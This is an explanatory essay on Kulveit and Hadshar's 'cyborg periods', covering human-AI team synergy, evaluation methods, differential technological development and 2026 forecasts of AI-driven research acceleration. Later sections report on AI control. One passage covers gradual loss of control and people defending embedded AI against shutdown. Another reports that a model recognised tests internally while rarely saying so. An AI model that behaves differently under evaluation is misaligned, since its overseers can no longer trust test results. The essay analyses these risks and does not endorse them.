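# Cyborg periods: Kulveit and Hadshar on multiple AI transitions

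## What Kulveit and Hadshar argue

A cyborg period is a stage in a field's development when people working with AI systems do better than either people or AI alone. In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argued that AI will overtake people at different times in different fields, and that many fields will go through a cyborg period on the way. They thought these periods might be short, and that much of what decides whether advanced AI goes well or badly would happen during them.

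The essay is a few pages long and mostly bullet points. It appeared on 22 February 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a lot of informal writing about AI risk, and also on the EA Forum, the equivalent site for the effective altruism movement. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three months earlier and would release GPT-4 three weeks later, so the essay's examples describe a world with much weaker AI than today's.

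The work came out of ACS, the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. Kulveit and Hadshar say in a closing note that most of the ideas came from Kulveit and from private discussions he had with a few others, and that Hadshar did most of the writing. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he co-founded ACS, according to *Jan Kulveit*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Hadshar was a project manager at the same institute and later became a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation. Her staff page there, *Rose Hadshar*, lists her work on how fast AI might advance and who might control it.

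The group's outlook explains much of the essay. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and much of it starts from the simple case of one person and one AI system. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit objected that this leaves out too much of the real problem. He expects many kinds of intelligence to coexist, with people and AI systems both holding some real power. Much older writing on AI safety assumed that the first really powerful system would be so superior that it would decide everything, and he doubts that the world is heading that way. If he is right, there is no single date when AI will overtake humanity, and people who speak of "AGI timelines" (forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive) are treating several dates as one.

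### Three periods and two transitions

Kulveit and Hadshar divide human activity into domains, such as chess, coding or alignment research, that can each change at their own pace. They describe three periods that a domain may go through.

| Period | How people and AI compare | Examples given in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | People clearly outperform AI, which is at most a little help | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
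| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone | Programming, visual art, trading |
| AI period | AI outperforms people, and human input adds nothing or makes results worse | Chess, go, shogi (Japanese chess) |

A human-AI team here means one or more people and AI systems working on the same task, which other writers call a "centaur". A transition is a domain's move from one period to the next, so a domain that goes through all the periods has two transitions, one into the cyborg period and one out of it. Kulveit and Hadshar say that chess and go both had cyborg periods before AI became dominant, though a commenter disputed whether chess has left its own. They also say that global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades.

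Two quantities make the scheme easier to handle. Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than without it. Synergy is how much better a team performs than the better of its two members alone. If H is the score of the unaided person, A that of the AI and T that of the team, then

uplift = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Suppose a person scores 60 on some task, the AI scores 50 and the two together score 75. Uplift and synergy are both 15, and the domain is in a cyborg period. If the AI then improves until it scores 90 alone, and the team also scores 90, uplift doubles to 30 but synergy falls to zero, and the domain has entered its AI period. People in that domain may feel, correctly, that AI has never helped them more, even though they now contribute nothing. Synergy can turn negative if people overrule the AI when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.

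The start of the cyborg period is less clear, because how much AI help is enough is a matter of judgement. If the AI scores only 20 but saves the person a little typing, so that the team gets 62, the team scores higher than either member alone. Kulveit and Hadshar would still call this a human period. They allow that AI becomes "a bit helpful" before the human period ends, and they reserve the cyborg period for cases where people and AI are at least comparably powerful and have different strengths and weaknesses.

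### The argument

Put in order, the reasoning of *Cyborg Periods* goes like this:

1. AI overtakes people at different times in different domains.
2. In some domains, greater capability brings a large increase in power to whoever has it.
3. The order in which these domains change therefore shapes how the world turns out, including how large the existential risk is (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects).
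4. During a cyborg period people acting through human-AI teams have more power than people had before, and they can see better what very advanced AI will look like.
5. The most important work on reducing existential risk, and the key decisions about deploying AI, will therefore probably fall in cyborg periods.
6. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.
7. So cyborg periods could be pivotal even if they are brief, and people should prepare to use them well.

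The claim that AI transitions happen at different times in different domains is the best supported. By Kulveit and Hadshar's classification, AI had already taken over chess by early 2023 but had hardly touched alignment research, so the claim doesn't depend on a forecast. It is harder to show that the order of the transitions matters. Kulveit and Hadshar sketch a few possible worlds, including one where coordination (the ability of people, companies and states to reach and keep agreements) improves before most other things, and conclude that speeding up some domains relative to others could be very valuable. They acknowledge that this restates an old idea, usually called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

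The essay gives no separate reason why the key deployment decisions should fall in cyborg periods, but one is easy to supply. Somebody has to decide to hand a job over to AI, and that decision comes up when the AI is good enough to be tempting and people still run the process, which is roughly what a cyborg period is. The reasoning is weaker in a domain that jumps straight from human to AI performance, or where nobody decides to hand the job over because thousands of firms each adopt a slightly better tool every few months.

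The step about it being too late needs the most qualification. Even if AI has taken over chess, no catastrophe followed, because chess engines influence nothing except the next move. Losing a domain is dangerous only if that domain carries power over others, or if people lose so many domains that they have nothing left to bargain with. Kulveit and Hadshar concede most of this. They say that the claim seems true at a general level, but that for particular domains it probably depends on the order of transitions.

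Kulveit and Hadshar say little about how changing course becomes impossible, but Kulveit partly explained this two months later in *Talking publicly about AI risk* (2023). In an interview for the Czech press, he had answered the common question of why people could not just switch off a dangerous system. He compared it to the New York Stock Exchange, which nobody could shut down in practice because enough people would always defend it. People might protect an AI system in the same way if it were deeply enough embedded in human affairs. He thought a sudden takeover less likely than a continuous loss of control, in which people gradually stop understanding what is going on and stop being able to influence it. On this account, people become unable to change course because they depend on AI, and they may not notice when this happens.

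### Which domains matter most

Kulveit and Hadshar name five domains in which more capability, automation or speed seems particularly important:

- Research, especially AI research and alignment research.
- Human coordination.
- Persuasion.
- Cultural evolution, meaning the way ideas and norms spread, compete and change. In 2023 AI already influenced which ideas spread and how fast, but it hardly created any. The authors compare this to farmers who bred better crops long before anyone could engineer a gene. They thought AI might later generate the ideas too, until most cultural change took place in computers and under different selection pressures from those in human brains.
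- Strategic goal seeking, or long-term planning in open-ended settings. Leading a company is their example, and they placed it in the human period.

Kulveit and Hadshar also list a lower tier of domains that seemed less central but "could end up mattering a lot": cybersecurity, military strategy, nuclear command and control, coding, and some kinds of engineering and manufacturing, including nanotechnology and chip design. They say they have probably missed some.

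Getting much better at any of these could make somebody much more powerful. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore suggest that it will sometimes help to think of power as a total, so that one can compare how much of it AI has automated in different domains. They don't propose a unit for measuring power, and it is not obvious what the unit would be. For example, it is unclear how many successful cyberattacks equal one successful propaganda campaign.

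The ranking is debatable. Coding is in the lower tier, but a large part of AI research is writing and running code, so a transition in coding would almost directly affect AI research, which is in the top tier. Chip design has a similar connection, since better chips allow larger AI systems. The two tiers make more sense as a guess about where power will eventually appear than as a guide to which changes to watch first.

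Kulveit and Hadshar argue that people tend to see the transition in their own field of expertise as the decisive one. Someone with a research background can easily picture how automated research would transform persuasion, warfare and everything else, and so concludes that automating research matters most. But changes in other domains could also affect research. Automated persuasion or automated cultural evolution could make certain lines of research unpopular and draw attention and talented people away from them, and a researcher who watched only the research domain would not see why.

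Kulveit and Hadshar offer no evidence that specialists think this way, though the claim seems plausible. It also applies to them, since they work on alignment and put research first on their list. Their stronger point is that no domain's transition can safely be treated as the one that determines all the others.

### What is definition and what is forecast

Some of the essay's claims are true by definition, which can make the claims next to them seem more certain than they are. Kulveit and Hadshar say that a domain's capabilities are higher in its cyborg period than in its human period. They acknowledge that this follows from the definition of a cyborg period, in which teams outperform unaided people. They add that a larger share of the domain will be automated and that progress will therefore probably speed up. That prediction is plausible, but it could be wrong, because a domain can automate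 half of its work and still be limited by the half that is slow.

Kulveit and Hadshar write that humans, through human-AI teams, will be more powerful actors than before. This follows from the teams being stronger if the people in them are steering. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which a small group of people, perhaps 5% to 10% of the general population by the researcher's estimate, worked with AI and beat both the best individual humans and the best AI models running alone. They roughly matched the expert markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The people followed hunches that the data did not obviously support, the AI brought them back toward the evidence, and they then explored further from there.

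That closely fits the definition of a cyborg period. Yet when the researcher read the transcripts of these sessions, she could not tell who was making the decisions. The team had clearly become more capable, but it is unclear how much of the gain was the human's. Another group in the same study did worse than AI alone, so whether this counts as a cyborg period depends on which teams one includes.

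The claim that cyborg periods will occur in the domains that matter is also a forecast. In his April 2023 post, Kulveit listed "There will be cyborg periods" among his expectations. He based this on expecting a continuous takeoff, in which AI abilities grow without one great leap (though not necessarily slowly), and on expecting abilities spread across many systems to be more powerful than any single system. Someone who thinks that one AI will improve itself from mediocre to unbeatable within days has little reason to expect a cyborg period in any important domain.

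Kulveit and Hadshar's most important forecast is that cyborg periods will be pivotal, and they support it mostly by describing what they expect. They think the periods will be weird, with impossible things becoming possible and different domains changing at very different rates. A cyborg period in any one of a few important domains, such as research or persuasion, would probably be enough for the whole world to start feeling strange. They also think the periods will give people unusual leverage and may go by fast enough to feel like crises. In their view, people could use this leverage for coordination and alignment, but they could also use it unwisely, put it into activities that raise the risk, or widen the gap between those who have it and those who do not.

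Kulveit and Hadshar also allow that some domains may never enter an AI period, which would leave people useful in them indefinitely. In other domains, the cyborg period may be very brief or may not happen at all. They are unsure whether they have divided the world into domains of the right size, because each domain on their list contains sub-domains and skills that may advance at different speeds. Research, for example, could be in all three periods at once, with choosing a question, running an experiment and checking a proof each in a different period.

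Transitions in different domains affect one another's timing, and Kulveit and Hadshar think it unlikely that anyone can forecast the path accurately with the present understanding of how they interact. This is their largest concession, and it makes their advice to speed up some domains relative to others hard to apply, since choosing which domains to speed up requires some idea of the effects. Their answer is to get very good at correcting course along the way, which requires people who can recognise a domain's move from one period to the next as it happens.

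## How to tell which period a field is in

The most direct way to place a field is to give the same task to people alone, an AI alone and a team of both, then compare the scores. If, for example, people score 60, the AI 70 and the team 80, the task is in its cyborg period. If the scores are 60, 90 and 88, it is in its AI period, because synergy is −2 and the AI gets the best result without people.

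Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a real experiment that produced both outcomes. People sorted items with advice from an AI, and the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same from task to task. Two of the tasks came out like this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
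|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

People got more uplift from the AI on the hotel reviews, even though the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. Someone who measured only uplift would have picked the wrong task for teamwork.

That mistake is easy to make because many studies never test the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann's 2025 paper, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reports on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI help. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but they measure it against people alone, so in the terms used here it is uplift. We can't tell from this gain whether GPT-4o alone would have scored higher than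 people using it.

Even with all three scores, the result depends on who is in the team. Riedl and Weidmann found that solving problems alone and solving them with an AI are separate abilities, so an expert who is new to AI may work poorly with it. A negative synergy can therefore mean that a field has left its cyborg period, or only that these people worked badly with this AI. The first explanation becomes convincing only after several failures with good people and different ways of working.

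"AI alone" is also ambiguous. *Cyborg evals*, a 2026 essay on testing human-AI teams, describes an Anthropic engineer who built custom software to run a group of Claude agents, set them to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and then mostly walked away. Whether the custom software counts as human help is a matter of convention, which testers should settle before comparing scores.

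### Why a team can lose to its own AI

A team could score 88 when its AI alone scores 90, even though the people could have accepted every answer the AI gave. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* objected that a chess player with an engine can always play the engine's move. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who works with Kulveit at ACS, addressed the general objection in another comment. He wrote that adding more thinking to a system should in principle not make it worse, but only in a very idealised case. If the human's advice is worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, nobody may be able to pick out the remaining 0.1% reliably.

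Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets one wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches a wrong decision 80% of the time and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct ones. On average the reviewer removes 0.8 errors and adds 9.99, so the team makes about 10 errors where the AI alone would have made one. To break even, the reviewer could wrongly override only about 0.08% of the correct decisions, or one in 1,250.

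More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The team makes fewer errors than the AI if

w < c × e / (1 − e)

If the AI gets one decision in ten wrong, the same reviewer could spoil almost 9% of the correct decisions and still be useful. An improvement in the AI can therefore make a helpful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer gets no worse at the job.

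This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If one of the AI's rare errors is more than about 12.5 times as harmful as a wrong override, keeping the reviewer is safer, even though the team is less accurate than the AI alone.

Someone who always defers avoids the loss, but this raises synergy only to zero. People therefore need not make things worse, as the objection holds, but that is no reason to think they make things better.

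### How to split $1,000

Gavenčiak thought it more useful to look at costs. Imagine a budget of $1,000 for a project and work out the best way to divide it between people and AI:

- In a human period, all of it should go to people.
- In a cyborg period, each should get some, and neither share should fall to zero even if its price changed about tenfold.
- In an AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving the last dollar to people would make the result worse.

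The tenfold condition rules out mixtures of human and AI work that exist only because of current prices. Suppose a publisher employs a proofreader only because a second check by the AI costs slightly more. A small cut in the AI's price would end the arrangement, but it would be odd to say that proofreading had entered a new period that day.

Gavenčiak admitted that the test does not always give a clear answer. Some artists and philosophers already use weak AI for parts of their work, so someone has to decide which parts of a project count as its core. Even a very capable AI that did what people wanted would need them to tell it what they wanted, and he was unsure whether to count this as a cyborg period or an AI period.

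GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, provided a good test case in 2026 when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in another programming language, Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced over 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove the project, estimated that it took around $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of his own time.

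Calculating the split between AI and Toub requires assuming a salary. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, writing about a similar use of AI, describes a company that pays $300,000 a year for an engineer. At that rate, three weeks of Toub's time cost about $17,000, so out of every $1,000 spent, about $874 went to AI and $126 to Toub. His real share was probably larger because he is a senior engineer; at $1 million a year, it would have been about a third.

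Both figures leave out his colleagues. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says these colleagues built the parts that connect the software to other programs and reviewed the work, but that no human read all 800,000 lines. Much of the checking was automatic. GitHub replaced the old program piece by piece and ran its existing tests against the new code throughout (Downie 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

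At ten times the price, the AI bill would have been $1.2 million. Toub estimated that without AI agents a whole team would have needed a year or two, and five engineers for one year would cost $1.5 million at the assumed salary. GitHub would therefore still have paid for AI, if it had gone ahead at all. It would probably still have paid for human work if engineers had been ten times as expensive. Somebody had to decide how to divide the work and whether the result was good enough to release. Three weeks of that would have cost $170,000 at the higher price, which is not absurd compared with the cost of a team for a year.

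This test places the rewrite in a cyborg period, but not conclusively. GitHub's bill shows how it split its spending, but another split might have worked better, and nobody tried the project without the engineers. A rewrite is also unusually easy to hand to AI because, as Engineer's Codex notes, the old program serves as a specification for the new one. A new product has no such specification, so human judgement may matter more in designing one.

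### When people stopped mattering in chess

Chess is the standard example of a field that has been through all three periods, but people disagree about when the last one began. According to *Cyborg evals*, the best computers and the best humans were about equal in 1997, and computers were ahead by 2005. Human-AI teams still beat computers alone from 2005 to 2007, when freestyle chess, in which entrants could consult any program, was at its peak. People dispute whether humans added anything from 2010 to 2017. According to the essay, there has been no human advantage since 2017, the year of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

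On that timeline, human-AI teams were winning after AI had overtaken people. So a person who is worse than the AI overall can still help it if they are better at some part of the job and know which part.

Kulveit and Hadshar put chess in its AI period in 2023. A commenter asked why, citing a Stack Exchange discussion that suggested human-AI teams were still better than engines. Someone replied that the evidence there was poor. One chart came from a person selling financial advice and gave engine ratings that differed from those published elsewhere, and an interview dated from 2016. Ratings were also hard to compare because engines usually play each other on equal hardware.

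The respondent also conceded that a top player might still add something, but guessed that spending $1 million on computing power instead would add more, and classed chess as in its AI period "for most practical purposes". The first commenter still wanted clear evidence that the human contribution was negligible, and nobody in the thread cited a match between an engine and the same engine with a human partner.

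The two sides were partly applying different tests. A human might give a team a tiny edge over an AI running the same engine on the same hardware, and by the performance test chess would then still be in its cyborg period. But the budget test would put chess in its AI period if spending the human's fee on hardware would add more strength than the human does.

That edge may be hard to detect even in correspondence chess, which ought to be the best place to look for it because players have days to think about each move and can consult engines. Commenters on both sides noted that strong play there mostly ends in draws. If play is close to perfect, a human has almost no room to improve on it, and the scores can't show whether the human is useless or gives help that no longer affects the result.

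### What the experiments have found

In a 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure synergy across many tasks. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

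Teams beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of people and AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In other words, there was solid uplift and negative synergy. The averages concealed large differences:

| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
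| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |

The figure for creative tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it, which would explain the results for birds and hotel reviews.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because they largely concern older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In its October 2026 run, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found an uplift of 0.53 and a synergy of −0.35 from an almost entirely new set of experiments. The uplift figure uses 1,955 effect sizes, but the synergy figure uses only the 171 that came with a score for AI alone.

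These figures don't establish that synergy is falling, because the confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap a good deal, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When people and AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in a small experiment, and the team then has to beat whichever was luckier.

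The averages also don't mean that most fields have entered their AI period. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which is the arrangement in which wrong overrides do damage. Only three experiments divided the job between people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with higher synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further because the experiments differed in many other ways. The negative averages are good evidence against having people check everything an AI does, but much weaker evidence against working with AI at all.

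### Why measurement is getting harder

The performance test requires people willing to work without AI, and in programming they are becoming scarce. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in the first half of 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August it began a second experiment, with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

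METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and new ones 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Since the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger.

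People's unaided work is also changing. Programmers who have come to depend on AI are probably slower without it than they were in 2023. If so, measured uplift can rise even when teams of people and AI are no better than before, because the people working without AI have got worse. *Cyborg evals* compares these programmers to steel made since the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s, which is slightly radioactive, so makers of some scientific instruments have to salvage older metal from shipwrecks.

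The score of people working without AI matters less for spotting the end of a cyborg period than for spotting its start. Once AI alone beats people alone, synergy is the team's score minus the AI's. Researchers can measure that without asking anyone to give up AI, but they have to test the AI working alone, which METR's experiments did not do.

### New ways to test teams

*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current AI model with people who use its successor. That would measure practical progress without asking anyone to work unaided, but it can't identify a field's period, because both groups include people. A variant in the same essay can, by comparing a model alone with the same model plus a person and tracking this "cyborg gap" from one model to the next until it closes. The tasks would have to be hard enough that teams don't all get full marks, and close to work that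 people are paid to do. The essay lists existing AI tests that might be suitable, but none had published scores for teams.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", which also measure how much each side's effort is worth. If *K* is the computing budget and *L* the minutes of human time, the team's performance is

Y = f(K, L)

The score is f(0, L) for people alone and f(K, 0) for AI alone. The lab also wants testers to report ∂f/∂L, the gain from one more minute of human time.

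Gavenčiak's test can be written in the same notation. If a unit of computing costs *p* and a minute of human time costs *w*, the best split is the choice of *K* and *L* that maximizes f(K, L) while pK + wL = 1,000. The best *L* can be zero because human time makes the result worse, or because it helps less than the same money spent on computing. In the second case, the performance test would still indicate a cyborg period, so two people using different tests can disagree about whether chess is in one and both be right. The lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation.

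*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual practice of testing an AI alone against a human alone encourages developers to build replacements for people. It cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. The 2023 essay presented cyborg periods mainly as something to prepare for, while the newer paper implies that developers can partly determine how well people and AI work together by choosing what to measure.

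It isn't clear how much benchmarks matter here. A company that wants to cut its wage bill will pay for AI that replaces staff whatever researchers measure, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong that pressure is compared with the pressure from benchmarks. Human-AI teams are worth measuring either way, because otherwise nobody can tell when people have stopped helping.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep the cheap tests of AI alone for routine screening. For early work on collaboration, they suggest simulated human partners, though they concede that these probably understate real people's tiredness and biases. They would test systems close to release with real participants. Their proposed first benchmark gives real software problems from GitHub to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working alongside AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and come back to it later. Testers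 would record how often people accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether they were right to. These records would provide the catch rate and the wrong-override rate for the reviewer calculation above. Testers would also measure people's unaided skill before and after the benchmark.

The people-alone group would have the same recruitment problem METR had. Having researchers choose the problems would at least stop developers from holding back the ones they least want to do by hand. If nobody joined the group anyway, the other three groups could still show whether people were adding anything to the AI.

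## Choosing which transitions to speed up

If people can influence when different fields change, they have to decide which fields should change first. *Cyborg Periods* shows three possible trajectories. On A and B, AI automates coordination faster than AI research, and on C it automates AI research faster.

Kulveit and Hadshar also describe a possible world in which cultural evolution and AI research change first, and people's views of what is acceptable change quickly in unexpected directions. Governments might regulate the leading AI companies heavily or nationalise them, or an ideology that treats giving power to AI as virtuous might spread. In a second possible world, coordination and manufacturing change first. People might use fairly narrow AI systems to bargain over how much power AI should have in politics and the economy, and a "dominant coalition" might become strong enough to enforce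 safety.

Kulveit and Hadshar suggest lowering existential risk by automating coordination faster than power, or by automating alignment research faster than AI research. The first approach is hard to define because coordination is itself a source of power. A coalition that can enforce safety rules on everyone can probably enforce other things too. The second is clearer, but the two kinds of research share many tools, so a better coding agent speeds up both.

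Both routes are forms of differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He argued that people who can't prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to delay it and develop defences first. For example, he wanted to promote vaccines and diagnostics while holding back biological weapons.

Suppose that, at the present pace of research, alignment needs six more years and dangerous AI is four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI research, alignment takes three years and dangerous AI arrives in two, so alignment still comes too late. Doubling the speed of alignment research alone would finish it a year before dangerous AI arrives, while halving the speed of AI research alone would leave two years to spare.

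Nobody has numbers like these, so the advice to get good at correcting course still applies. But because some preparations take years, people also have to guess which changes will come first.

### Three paths to advanced AI

Forethought, the organisation Hadshar later joined, took up that question in December 2025. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three paths, each with its own priorities:

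- Silent intelligence explosion: AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very rapidly. Superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, then arrives in a world much like today's. People should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to slow AI development together, and leave most other problems until later.
- Turbocharged economy: AI agents speed up many industries and most research, though research still needs people. AI becomes a much bigger political issue, and governments may struggle to keep up. People should work out technical and legal rules for AI agents and try to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.
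- Epistemics first: AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Large-scale agreements may become possible that nobody could reach today, so people should start planning for them. They should also guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

People can change the order of these transitions or improve how an early one goes. To change the order, they might give some technologies more funding or speed up their adoption. To improve an early transition, they might find ways to measure how trustworthy AI advisers are before millions of people rely on them.

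Forethought thinks early transitions often offer more leverage. They are easier to predict, and only people alive before them can prepare for them, while later ones will get attention from more people and a lot of AI labour. Forethought allows that some later changes need early preparation, and that the earliest changes may be too small to matter much. The argument also depends on there being enough time between transitions for those extra people and AI labour to help.

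### If AI research outruns everything else

Someone who expects a silent intelligence explosion can agree that the order of transitions matters and still ignore most of this advice. If AI goes from useful to superhuman within a year or so, better negotiation tools and new laws for AI agents will arrive too late. Effort should then go into automated safety research and preparing a slowdown. If the safety work succeeds, superintelligent AI can help with the remaining problems. Few other people would see this coming, so each person who did could make an unusually large difference.

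METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supported this view. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

That may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it implies a much larger speedup for the researchers. In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates add:

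g(capability) = g(compute) + g(algorithms)

Suppose compute and algorithms used to improve equally fast. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the growth rate of capability. Because the estimates are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computers for experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then speed up four to nine times for progress to speed up two to three times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speedup needed to ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

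Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew similar conclusions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

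The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

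The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. Three months later, they inferred from METR's report an AI-driven acceleration that had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. They may have been right to change their minds, but people planning around their forecasts should expect further revisions.

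Forethought had already answered the case for concentrating on a silent explosion. It argued that AI would probably transform a good deal before it became superintelligent, because existing AI seemed close to powering other important changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it works well enough. Forethought also doubted that people today were well placed to help in a silent explosion. That path looked unusually dangerous, so there was reason to try to leave it by speeding up other uses of AI.

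METR's findings weaken the part of this reply about time. They weaken the claim that other changes will come first less, because AI had already transformed some programming work by the time of the report. The explosion, if it comes, will follow changes that people can notice. But a change that comes first can still come too late to help. For example, a tool that drafts treaties in 2026 is useless for controlling AI in 2027 if no government trusts it until 2029.

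The two sides partly agree about coordination. A slowdown requires rival companies, and probably rival states, to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. Anyone who wants a slowdown therefore has a reason to speed up coordination, as long as the tools could be ready in time.

### Why alignment research may fall behind

Speeding up alignment research has a different problem. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will help alignment research less than capability research, which makes AI more powerful.

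The main reason is that an AI system learns and searches well when its attempts can be scored. Programming attempts can be, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, the best published result rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. There is no comparable score for honesty, or for whether a system will accept correction when the stakes are high.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity showed signs of recognising a test in about 29% of transcripts, but its output mentioned this in only about 1%. A good result may therefore reveal little about behaviour outside the test. An AI system can't fake the speed of its code in the same way, because someone can run the code and time it.

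Alignment research also has to settle conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what a system should do when the people it serves disagree. Automated agents can help with the parts of the research where results can be scored reliably, and at Anthropic they have already beaten a human baseline on one such problem. They could finish those parts quickly and leave researchers with the parts that nobody knows how to grade.

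If Lermen is right, automating research in general pushes the world away from Kulveit and Hadshar's second route. Companies could compensate by shifting resources toward alignment. Suppose automation makes capability research ten times as productive and alignment research only three times as productive. To keep the old balance, a company would have to more than triple the resources it gives to alignment relative to capabilities. This is technically possible, but a company in a race has little reason to do it alone.

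### How long cyborg periods might last

The value of this preparation depends on how long people have to use it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used chess as a precedent when he said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects people and AI to keep working together for 10 to 20 years. He thinks the period will end only when AI is so superior that people get in the way, computing power is abundant, other bottlenecks are gone and nobody wants anything specifically from humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds 10 to 20 years plausible if AI does not rapidly improve itself and people stay in control. He thinks Krier's conditions for the end are too strict,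 because slow human colleagues are costly and a firm may need very few of them. He also expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the period.

By November, Mowshowitz doubted that the first of his conditions would hold. After METR's report, he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), "We are running out of time." RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

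Amodei's forecast was about software, while Krier's was about work in general, including physical jobs and services where customers want a person. A cyborg period could end in 2027 in programming but continue for decades in nursing.

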